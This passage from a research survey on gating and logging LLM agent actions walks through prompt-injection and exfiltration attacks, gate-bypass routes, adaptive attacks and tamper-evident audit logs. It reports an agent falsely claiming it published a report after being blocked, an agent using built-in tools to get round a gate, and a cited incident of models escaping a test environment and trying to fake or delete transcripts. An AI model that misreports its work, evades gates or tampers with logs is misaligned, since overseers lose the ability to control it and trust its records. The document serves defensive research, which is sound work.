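Even without an attacker, past data can mislead once the gate starts to block actions. Suppose two email agents behaved identically before the company installed a gate, and each tried to send a confidential file to an outside address. When the gate blocks them, one agent stops, but the other uploads the file to a public folder. Records from before the gate cannot distinguish the two agents, because neither had yet been blocked. Ray proves that no method using only such records and the judge's scores can work out the true trade-off in every case.

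The best decision therefore depends partly on what a refusal will cause. In Ray's analysis, the gate should block an action if

λ*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ

where *p* is the probability that the action is a violation, λ is the weight given to a violation, *w* is the cost of blocking a compliant action, and Γ is the additional future cost that blocking brings. Suppose *p* is 0.2, λ is 10 and *w* is 1. The left side is then 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the gate should block the action if a refusal has no later consequences. If a refusal tends to provoke further attempts with an expected cost of 1.5, allowing the action is better on average.

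In a small mathematical model of an agent that may try again, Ray compared gates at the same level of risk. A gate that used its whole history had an expected cost of 0.55, compared with 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold. In practice, this approach requires a model of how the agent responds to refusals, which designers seldom have.

Ray also ran an agent on 949 attacked AgentDojo tasks, first without a gate and then with each of two judges:

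| Gate | Actions blocked | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Three-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Seven-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most actions. The larger one hardly affected the agent's work, but the fall in successful attacks could have been due to chance.

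A further test compared the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the larger judge, 29 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 22 succeeded only when it was on. With the smaller judge, 34 succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 only when it was on. Ray concludes that blocking an action can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Replaying old records would not reveal those cases, so designers have to rerun the agent with the gate in place.

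## How do attacks get past correctly enforced rules?

A gate that relies on a judge can fail because an attacker misleads the judge. But attacks also get past gates that apply exact rules and never make a mistake in applying them. The causes fall into four groups, which the email agent can illustrate:

- The rules permit the harmful act. The agent may write to customers, and an attacker gets it to send one of them a false invoice.
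- Harmless steps add up to harm. Each of fifty refunds is below the limit for a single refund, but together they empty the account.
- The attacker supplies the facts that a rule relies on. The agent may pay only the landlord, and the gate takes the landlord's account number from a forged letter.
- The action bypasses the gate. The agent may not send attachments, but a script that it starts uploads the file directly.

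Stricter rules stop many attacks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four gates on the same 33 harmful variants of tool calls. A list of permitted tools let 27 through. Simple checks on the arguments, such as the recipient of a message, let 18 through, and more careful checks let 6 through. The strictest gate allowed only the actions and targets that the user's task required, and it let 1 through. In tests with two small open models, one model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of attacked runs and the other in 84%, but with this gate only 1.3% and 7.7% of the attacks succeeded.

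### When the rules permit the harmful act

Most attacks that got past the strictest gate put harmful content in a permitted action. For example, the agent wrote a false version of a report it was supposed to write, or sent a permitted email with a link to a fraudulent site. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that further checks on arguments cannot eliminate these attacks.

A person can review the content instead. The researchers simulated an attacker with complete control of the model. Against the strictest gate, the attacker succeeded in 23.1% of runs, but never with an action the researchers rated as severe. When a person also reviewed minor actions after the agent had read untrusted material, the rate fell to 8.7%. This required roughly one approval request for every two ordinary tasks. These figures depend on the assumption that reviewers catch 90% of violations at first and fewer as they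 tire. With reviewers but no gate, the attacker eventually got a severe action approved in every run by asking repeatedly.

A gate may also miss an attack because it checks for a different kind of harm. *AuthGuard-R* describes a hospital robot delivering medicine to nurse station 101. Its camera picks up a printed notice that the station is closed and deliveries should go to station 103. The robot can drive there without hitting anyone or breaking a speed limit, so a gate that checks only physical safety allows the trip, even if an attacker put up the notice to send the medicine to the wrong place.

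The defence is a second gate that checks whether anyone authorised the trip. An operator cryptographically signs a mission description that specifies the robot, object, destination, permitted sensors and time limit, so nobody else can change them. The notice can still influence the model's plan, but the gate compares each action with the signed mission.

The researchers wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe. A safety gate alone allowed all 11. Adding a second gate blocked them all and allowed seven legitimate actions. In 240 further trials with two language models, the models proposed an unauthorised action 109 times, and the second gate blocked it every time. These trials checked planned actions in software, without a robot or a physical simulator.

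The second gate also stops legitimate changes. If station 101 really is closed, the robot has to wait until an operator signs a new mission. The gate also enforces only what the mission contains. In an early run, it accepted an unwanted return to base because the mission did not make a low battery a condition for returning.

### A secret inside an approved upload

A message to an approved destination can still be unsafe. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a coding agent that sometimes has to upload a status report to an approved server. The agent works in a sandbox without a network connection, so a separate program, the mediator, sends its requests after a gate approves them. The gate checks each request's destination but not its contents.

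The agent is allowed to read a file of secret settings because it may need them for its ordinary work. In the attack, text planted in the project's files leads the agent to include a secret in its upload. The gate approves the destination, and the mediator delivers the secret.

The researchers ran 7 attack tasks and 4 ordinary tasks twice under each of five arrangements (110 runs), then did the same with 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary tasks (300 runs). They counted an attack as harmful if a secret reached a test server, the agent contacted an unapproved server, or a protected file changed. They checked for these outcomes in the saved files and the servers' records, because a gate's log of refusals does not record what got out.

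| Arrangement | Harmful attacks, 110-run set | Ordinary tasks completed, 110-run set | Harmful attacks, 300-run set | Ordinary tasks completed, 300-run set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Gate only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Gate, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
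| The same, with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload, so half of the ordinary runs in the larger set failed. The mediator restored the uploads but let secrets leak again.

The content check refused any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. It stopped both leaks in the smaller set. In the larger set, one task leaked in both of its runs because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate study of 72 runs, the check also missed both secrets that the agent encoded. The researchers' measuring program missed three other encoded leaks, which they found only by decoding the servers' records afterwards. A test that reports no leaks may therefore have missed some.

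The 72-run study also included a stricter rule that forbade network requests and shell commands once the agent had read the secret file. No secret got out under this rule. However, in ordinary tasks, the gate blocked all ten requests and commands that the agent attempted after reading the file, most of which had nothing to do with the secret.

In another 80 runs, the researchers used two existing tools, the sandbox OpenShell and SafeAgents, which scans tool calls and refers some of them to a judge. Their own mediator again restored the legitimate uploads, and one attack again sent out the whole secret file, encoded, in both of its runs. The judge never examined those calls because the scanner did not refer them. In 12 other runs the judge gave no usable verdict, so the gate blocked the calls by default and the researchers left the runs unscored. When they replayed these cases with a higher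 limit on answer length, the judge returned a verdict every time.

The researchers then had the gate compare each upload with a short list of permitted messages. This blocked both attacks but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed it had published the report. A revised check treated the notations as equivalent, and in four new runs it stopped both attacks and allowed both legitimate uploads. So the false blocks came from formatting, not from checking content. But the revised check permits only a fixed public message to one address, and nobody could list the permitted messages in advance for an agent that writes its own reports.

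These experiments used one locally run model, two runs per test and attacks that the researchers wrote in advance. Both failures of the content check in the larger set came from a single task. Even with zero harmful runs out of 36, the true rate on these tasks could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. One leak proves that approving a destination can release a secret, but the experiments cannot show how often this would happen in a real company.

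### What exact rules cannot decide

Rules can be much more precise if they depend on what the agent has already found out. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate with such rules. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text the agent reads later cannot influence the initial policy.

A policy in Sapien describes permitted sequences of tool calls. It can set the order of calls, allow alternatives or repetition, and let two sequences overlap. It can also store the result of one call and compare the arguments of later calls with it. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the policy can require the agent to read the invoice list first, and then allow one payment, to Acme, for an amount on the list.

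Sometimes the user's request refers to instructions stored elsewhere, such as a to-do list. The policy then has a gap, which the system fills after the agent fetches the list. The policy can also use a judge for questions that code cannot answer, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely and could mislead every judge. They then looked for any sequence of calls that the policy permitted and that achieved the attacker's goal. For comparison, they applied the same test to a list of permitted tools that a model had written for each task:

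| Test | Attacks blocked by the tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on each of four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks on one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on each of four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon is a benchmark of tasks that often take dozens of steps. The attackers' goals in these tests used the same tools and data as the user's task, so a list of permitted tools was little help. Sapien blocked about twice as many attacks because it could also restrict the arguments and order of tool calls.

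On AgentDojo, 82.1% of the attacks that Sapien allowed depended on questions of meaning that its exact rules could not settle. Usually the agent had permission to write a message, a file or an answer, and the harm was in the content. In other cases, the user had told the agent to follow a document that the attacker could change. Another 16.1% used the agent's freedom to read, for example by having it visit a web page the attacker chose. Only 1.8% succeeded because the model had written a looser policy than it could have written in Sapien's language.

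More precise rules of the same kind would therefore stop few of the remaining AgentDojo attacks. However, the 82.1% includes cases that a working judge might have caught. It also reflects the choice of benchmark, since 36% of the successful attacks had the same goal, to make the agent output a certain sentence, and a gate on tool calls does not check an agent's final answer.

The agent completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with Sapien than without it. The slowdown was a larger drawback, with an average AgentDojo task taking 66 to 144 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. Most of the extra time went into writing the policy, so the relative delay was smaller on Toolathlon's longer tasks, where the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

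### Harmless steps that add up

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys office supplies. It needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend at most $250 a day. If a gate checks only the per-purchase limit, the agent can exceed the daily limit by making three $90 purchases, which total $270.

A running total like the one in Ray's daily cap prevents this, provided the gate can match each purchase to the right customer. If one customer uses several names or accounts, the gate may keep several totals, each below the limit.

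A gate can also check a total too early. An insurer requires a manager's review if a customer's losses over five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the gate allows an automatic quote. A second document then adds $75,000, but nothing repeats the check. Checking again immediately before the quote takes effect fixes this but adds a delay.

In another example, an insurance application needs review if it has three or more serious irregularities, and this one starts with four. One program corrects an address, another merges a duplicate record, and a third dismisses a small discrepancy in floor area. Each program stays within its powers, but the final check then counts only one irregularity, so the application avoids review. Kurady and colleagues propose recounting from the original documents. The company would have to keep those documents, and a model that recounts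 may make the same doubtful judgments as the earlier programs.

Repeated summaries can have a similar effect. In another example, five facts in an application support a review, but only one appears in the summary that the underwriter reads. Checking the original application would solve the problem, but it can take nearly as much work as deciding the case without automation. All these examples are invented, and none involves an attacker. Someone who knew the limits could exploit the same gaps deliberately, much as the attacker in the water tank example stayed below the alarm threshold.

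When the harm comes from combining information, the gate needs confidentiality labels like those in FIDES, because a running total doesn't help. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) applies one label to a whole session, so an agent that has queried a confidential database can no longer upload anything, even something harmless, to a public service.

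*ToolGuardian* (2026) reports that such combinations of calls were harder to control than single calls. With the rules that connect a source of data to a later destination removed, the gate still handled single calls correctly but failed on dangerous combinations. The greater burden was again the time people spent writing and testing the rules.

### Facts supplied by the attacker

Gates such as Progent and Sapien derive their policies from the user's request, so they must be able to identify which words came from the user. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) shows that this information can be lost in long conversations. When a conversation approaches the limit of what a model can process, the software has a model summarise the earlier part. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex inserted this summary as a user message in all 1,108 recorded cases of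 automatic summarisation.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. The description of one transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. The agent attempts the payment, and Progent blocks it because the user only asked a question. The software later summarises the conversation and lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then treats the summary as the user's request and writes a policy that permits exactly one payment, to the attacker.

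The attack can work without an injected instruction. In another test, the user had already named the account for the rent, but a notice from the attacker presented a different account as ordinary information. The user then asked the agent to pay the rent. When the gate derived its policy from a leading model's summary, it permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy generator and 59% with another. It never permitted that payment when it derived the policy from the user's own words.

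Better summaries cannot fully solve this. Suppose a gate accepts account numbers from genuine notices with probability *p*_real and from forged ones with probability *p*_forged. Fei and colleagues prove that if the gate has only the text, then

*p*_real − *p*_forged ≤ *d*

where *d* measures how far genuine and forged texts can be told apart, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a perfect distinction. If *d* is 0.1, a gate that accepts 95% of genuine notices must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. Summarising models often flagged injected instructions, which have no genuine counterpart, but rarely flagged a false account number in an ordinary notice.

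The defence attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the messages unchanged. The agent still works from the summary, but the gate derives its policy only from the tagged messages, after checking that none are missing or out of order. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent was using the summary.

If any check fails, the gate permits nothing, so an attacker who can tamper with the records can stop the agent from working. The defence also cannot verify information that the user tells the agent to take from a document. If the user asks it to pay the account named in the landlord's letter, for example, someone has to authenticate the letter.

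The researchers also changed Progent for the test. The version its developers supply normally writes its policy once per session, but the researchers had it write a new policy for each request because agents then completed 68% of later tasks, compared with 12% under the original policy. Keeping the original policy would avoid this attack but make the agent much less useful in a long conversation.

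Two other designs have similar requirements. *Pincer* (2026) requires that untrusted text never turn a refusal into a permission. It can also replace untrusted details, such as file names, with meaningless codes so that a misleading name has no effect. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lets an agent read and quote text that an attacker could have written, but that text alone may not determine protected parts of an action, such as which tool the agent uses or whether someone has approved the action. These rules make an agent less independent, because a document alone can no longer justify a protected action.

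### Routes around the gate

An agent can bypass a gate by reaching the same file or server another way, and the action will usually be missing from the gate's log too. In the 72-run study by Singh and Srinivasa, the gate checked file names against a list of protected files, and the agent changed a protected file through an alias (another name for the same file). The sandbox stopped these changes because it controlled access to the file itself.

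The operating-system checks in *ActPlane* catch many actions hidden inside scripts for the same reason, with little slowdown. But they could enforce only 45% of the 1,361 policies that the researchers found in 64 software projects. Another 38% depended on the contents of files, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or writing style. A check in the operating system therefore works best alongside a gate at the tool call.

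Designers also create new routes for attacks when they make exceptions for legitimate work. The mediator in Singh and Srinivasa's study left the sandbox intact but provided an approved route out of it, and that route needed its own content check.

### Testing by attackers who know the defence

Defences reported to stop almost all attacks have often failed once researchers designed attacks specifically against them. Testing with a fixed set of attacks measures how a defence performs against people who know nothing about it. Real attackers can study a published design, see which attempts fail and adjust the next one, just as malware authors add harmless material to a file until a classifier accepts it.

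A fixed test can hide the difference between a weak gate and a stronger one. Aljumaily and colleagues compared simple and careful argument checks in a simulation, and both let about 15% of attacks succeed when the attacker made one attempt and did not adapt. When the attacker had 25 attempts and varied the arguments, 84.6% of campaigns succeeded against the simple checks and 30.8% against the careful ones. The simulation relied on assumptions about how the model would respond to attacks, but the gates were working code.

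Exact rules have an advantage against a persistent attacker because persuasive wording cannot change what they allow. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested CoDA, a system that enforces a policy for each task, against an attacker who refined each attempt after watching the agent's behaviour. No attack succeeded when CoDA was given exact policies for the tasks. When a language model selected the policies, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios, more than with fixed attacks, and in none of the other three groups of scenarios. Fixed attacks greatly understated the danger, since they had compromised even undefended agents in only a small minority of scenarios.

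Testers need both fixed and adaptive attacks, because an adaptive attack isn't always stronger and a poor one can give false reassurance. In the *AuthGuard-R* tests, an attacking model rewrote its text after each failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 then proposed unauthorised actions in 20.0% of trials, up from 18.3% with fixed attacks, but the rate for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 83.3% to 60.0%. The adaptive attacks on Claude also produced unauthorised changes of destination, which the fixed attacks never had.

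Adaptive tests should also target the components around the rules. Fei and colleagues tried eight attacks on their own defence, including some that replayed old records through files the agent could write to. All eight failed, but the same kind of replay got past their version of a simpler filter that OpenAI uses in Codex.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed a fully hijacked agent, so they didn't have to guess how persuasive an attacker might be. Their result may be pessimistic, since it counts attacks that a real model would refuse to carry out. Their analysis also assumes that every tool call passes through the gate, so it doesn't cover routes that bypass it. Testers have to look for those routes on the running system and check which files changed and what data left the machine.

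## What is logged, and how is the log protected?

When an attack gets past a gate, or a gate blocks something harmless, the log may be the only evidence of what happened on a high-trust inference path, where nobody reviews decisions as they are made. An entry such as "malware quarantined, score 0.97" helps little because it omits the model version, the threshold and the other rules the gate applied.

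### What a decision record contains

A useful record covers everything that could have changed the decision. Much of this data is too large or too sensitive to copy into every entry, so systems often store a fingerprint of it instead. A fingerprint is the output of a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 64 characters. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

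Here are two invented records, one for the malware detector and one for the email agent:

| Field | Malware detector | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time of decision | 2 December 2026, 14:03:07 UTC | 3 December 2026, 10:15:22 UTC |
| Input | Fingerprint of `viewer.exe` | Fingerprints of the user's request and of two documents the agent had read |
| Versions | Detector 4.2, parser 1.8, policy 31 | Agent model 7.1, judge 2.3, policy 12 |
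| Score and threshold | Malware score 0.97; quarantine from 0.90 | Personal-data score 0.08; block from 0.30 |
| Facts used | File is in a downloads folder; 6 quarantines so far this hour, limit 20 | Recipient is outside the company; one document is confidential |
| Verdict and reason | Allow: not a system file, below the hourly limit | Hold for approval: external message after a confidential file |
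| Action and arguments | Quarantine `viewer.exe` on laptop 114 | Send email to `lena@supplier.example`; fingerprint of the full text |
| Approval | None needed | M. Okafor approved this recipient and text at 10:16:40 |
| Observed effect | File moved at 14:03:08 | Mail server accepted the message at 10:16:42 |

Some of these details would be impossible to recover later. An investigator can look up policy 31, but the count of six quarantines was correct only at that moment. A fingerprint can confirm that a stored file is the one the model received, but nobody can rebuild the file from it, so the company also has to keep the file. Rerunning the email agent on the same inputs might produce a different message, because language models' output is usually partly random, so the record has to include the action the model proposed.

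*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system for agents that records the proposed action separately from the command that ran. If an agent proposed deleting a test database and the production database disappeared, comparing the two entries would show whether the change happened before or after the proposal. The format also records delegation, so an investigator can find out which agent gave another its task.

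They leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on managing the risks of agents, recommend logging it, including plans the agent rejected. This reasoning can give an investigator useful leads, but a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its action. The gate's reason is better evidence of why the system allowed or refused something.

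A decision should be logged before the action runs, because an entry written only afterwards cannot show that a gate checked the action first. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format in which every refusal must be recorded before the action could have run. The observed effect has to go in a later entry that refers back to the decision, so each column in the table would be at least two entries.

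Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for policy checks and got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the policy field in their own format returned just that one. They wrote both the incident and the searches. A well-organised ordinary log might do nearly as well.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

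A hash chain makes each entry's fingerprint depend on all the entries before it. In the version used by Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, an authorisation system for agents, the fingerprint of entry *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *i* ∥ *r*ᵢ)

where *H* is the hash function, *r*ᵢ is the record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint and ∥ means joining the pieces together. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. Software must write each record in one agreed form before hashing it. Otherwise, as Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out, two systems could write the same event differently and get different fingerprints.

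Suppose a detector quarantined a company's payroll program at a score of 0.71, although the threshold was 0.90. The fingerprints in this example are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Record | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quarantine `game.exe`, score 0.97 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Quarantine `payroll.exe`, score 0.71 | 7c1e | b94d |
| 3 | Restore `payroll.exe` | b94d | e208 |

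To hide the mistake, someone changes 0.71 to 0.91 in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the chain still gets 7c1e for entry 1, but gets 35f0 for entry 2, which does not match the stored b94d. If the person who made the change also replaces b94d with 35f0 in entry 2, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still has b94d as its previous fingerprint.

### When someone rewrites the whole chain

An editor who controls the entire log can also update entry 3 to store 35f0 as the previous fingerprint, which gives entry 3 a new fingerprint, say 61aa. The chain is then consistent and passes the auditor's check. An ordinary laptop can redo a million entries this way within seconds. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, since entries 1 and 2 alone form a valid chain.

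The company that runs the log may have a motive to tamper with it, and so may an intruder. Agents can also threaten the log. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts.

Digital signatures prevent some rewrites. If the gate signs each entry with a private key, anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and an intruder without the private key cannot sign altered entries. But a company that controls the gate's key can still sign a false history.

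Giving different people different keys helps protect the log. *aiAuthZ* tags each user's message using a secret key that the gate also holds. This is fast, but Kodathala acknowledges that the gate could forge a message, so the tag proves nothing to an outsider who distrusts the company. If M. Okafor signed approvals with a private key that nobody else had, the company could not forge an approval.

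To expose a complete rewrite, someone outside the company's control needs a copy of the original last fingerprint. Depositing that copy with an outside party is called anchoring. Once e208 is deposited, a chain in which entry 3 has the fingerprint 61aa won't match it. Entries added since the last deposit are unprotected, so a company that anchors once a day can still rewrite up to a day of history. Brömme adds that an anchor shows only that a record existed by a certain time, not that it was true.

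### Who should hold the anchor?

| Place | How it works | Whom an auditor must trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| External append-only store | An outside provider accepts new data but refuses changes and deletions for a set period | The provider | The provider could help the company cheat |
| Transparency log | An operator publishes a growing list of fingerprints and can prove that each version extends the last | The operator, and watchers who compare the versions it gives to different people | Somebody has to keep watching |
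| Blockchain | Many independent computers keep copies of a shared ledger | The network as a whole | Fees, delays and dependence on the network |

An append-only store can hold the full log and preserve the evidence if the company's own machines fail. The store offers little protection if the company's administrators can switch off the ban on deletion. Transparency logs already help browser makers and website owners find wrongly issued website certificates.

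Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on an outside party to trust. Even then, the parties need to know which blockchain account belongs to the logging system, and someone has to store the records themselves. They accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper for two companies with an agreed auditor. They did not test these alternatives. For the malware detector, whose log mainly concerns one company and its auditor, an external append-only store is probably enough.

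### Moving the gate and log to another machine

Anchoring reveals tampering after the fact, but keeping the log out of the agent's reach is better. *aiAuthZ* puts the gate and the log on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each tool call must refer to the latest verified message from a user. The gate checks that user's role, the call's arguments and the number of recent calls, then adds its decision to the hash chain before it answers. The log therefore records the user identified by a cryptographic check, regardless of any sender named in the message.

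In Kodathala's tests on nine cases based on documented agent failures, the full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version without the identity check, which checked only the arguments, blocked four. In the five it missed, someone posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner was allowed to use.

In a separate test with eight attacks, 14 of 15 language models attempted at least one dangerous call. The gate blocked every such call, as expected, because its policy barred the user in question from those tools. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, excluding the network trip to the other machine.

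Like any gate, this one fails if the agent can bypass it. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used them to perform the sensitive action without going through the gate.

### What stronger protection costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* reduces the number of anchors by grouping entries into batches, for example of 100. It hashes the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. If *M*ₜ is the final value for batch *t*, the system anchors

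*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ∥ *R*ₜ₋₁)

which links each batch to the one before. To prove that an entry belonged to a batch of 100, the company has to disclose only that entry and seven other fingerprints, so the contents of the other 99 entries can stay private.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry because no later entry referred to it. Adding the batches revealed every edit and deletion. Only anchoring could expose a forked log, in which different people receive different but internally consistent histories.

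Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, so the protection added about 28. The paper describes the full 48 as added delay. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds or more because the system was closing a batch and signing its anchor, which it could do in the background. These delays are negligible next to the seconds a language model often takes.

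Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for plain logging. At a million decisions a day, the 512-byte events would take up about 190 gigabytes a year. Storing the files and emails that the fingerprints were computed from could take far more space.

The cost of anchoring depends mostly on the network. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and estimated prices for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second:

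| Events per batch | Longest unprotected period | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events immediately and routine ones in periodic batches. For the email agent, that could mean anchoring each external message immediately and everything it reads in hourly batches.

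### Deleting personal data

People may have a legal right to have their data deleted, but deleting an entry can break the chain. *aiAuthZ* solves this by hashing only the decision and a fingerprint of the content, and storing the content separately in encrypted form. To delete the content, the system clears the encrypted text, marks the entry and adds a new entry recording the deletion. The chain still passes every check because the hashed data hasn't changed.

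Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying a key. Here the gate keeps its master key, so copies of the text in backups stay readable until the company deletes those too.

*Agent Flight Recorder* gives each entry its own encryption key, so the company can let an auditor read three entries without exposing the rest. The system calculates these keys from a batch key, which it calculates from a master secret. If one entry's key is destroyed, it can therefore be recalculated as long as the batch key or the master secret survives. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law.

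The remaining fingerprint can reveal short or predictable content. For example, someone could find out which phone number an entry contained by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, if the system deletes the random value along with the content. The same risk is a reason to be careful about what goes on a blockchain, where nobody can delete a fingerprint later.

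The log is a target for attackers until it is deleted, because it contains both what users asked for and what the agent found. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice to secure logs separately for this reason.

### When the log is unavailable

A gate that cannot save a log entry can fail open, letting the action proceed unrecorded, or fail closed, blocking it. The decision service in Shaw's crash tests fails closed. Sharif's format would also require systems that European law classifies as high-risk to fail closed, because a record must come before any action that changes something outside the agent.

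Failing closed suits the email agent because a delayed email rarely does much harm. The malware detector needs the same exception for newly downloaded files that applies when its gate fails. Otherwise, an attacker could keep malware running by filling the log's disk. Each machine could hold its own records until the log is available again. Malware on the machine might alter them, so sending a copy to a second log would be safer.

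A failed anchor is less urgent, because the local log still works. *Agent Flight Recorder* lets actions continue, and the unprotected period grows until the connection returns. A dishonest company could delay its anchors, so someone outside the company has to notice when they stop arriving. The gate could also refuse consequential actions once, say, 1,000 entries were waiting to be anchored.

### Legal duties and draft standards

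Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not require hash chains or anchors.

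The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes that companies using high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months.

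Many security tools will fall outside these rules. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, and its entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection.

Where the duty applies, a log of system events may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs miss failures in how people and AI divide the work. For example, a log might show that M. Okafor approved an email but not what was on the screen at the time. *Agent Flight Recorder* includes the approval prompt in its records, which would fill that gap.

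No finished standard yet specifies what an agent's log must contain. Sharif's proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it expires on 19 February 2027 unless someone renews it. The August 2026 version still gives the AI Act's old starting date and wrongly describes Article 12 as requiring logs to follow recognised standards. Another individual draft, submitted to the IETF in September 2026, outlines an architecture for linking a user's intent to the permissions an agent receives and the actions it takes. In July, the IETF had declined a request for a session on the subject, which Kühlewind (2026) made in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*.

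*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft, while prEN 18229-1, a related European standard, had reached the public comment stage. The European standard matters more for the AI Act, because following it should eventually let a company presume that it meets the legal requirement. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page lists the planned publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the first deadline.

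Bengio and colleagues report that the US standards body NIST plans further guidance, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, including on threats that involve several agents. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. That catalogue already covers protecting logs from alteration and responding to logging failures, so agencies can apply those controls to learned components now.

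## What can an audit prove from the log?

A company can anchor its log with an outside party and still be unable to prove that "a person approves every external email". The anchor exposes later changes to the entries, but the entries may not settle the claim. According to Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies four things:

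- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

An audit can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. It is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one relevant action broke the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. An auditor cannot assess a claim such as "our agent is safe" from any log, because the claim doesn't specify a policy, period or decision rule.

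### One claim in five states

Zhao and colleagues apply this method to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. They made up the records for teaching and ran no agent. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao and colleagues narrow this to the claim that, in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm met version 3 of policy P-7.

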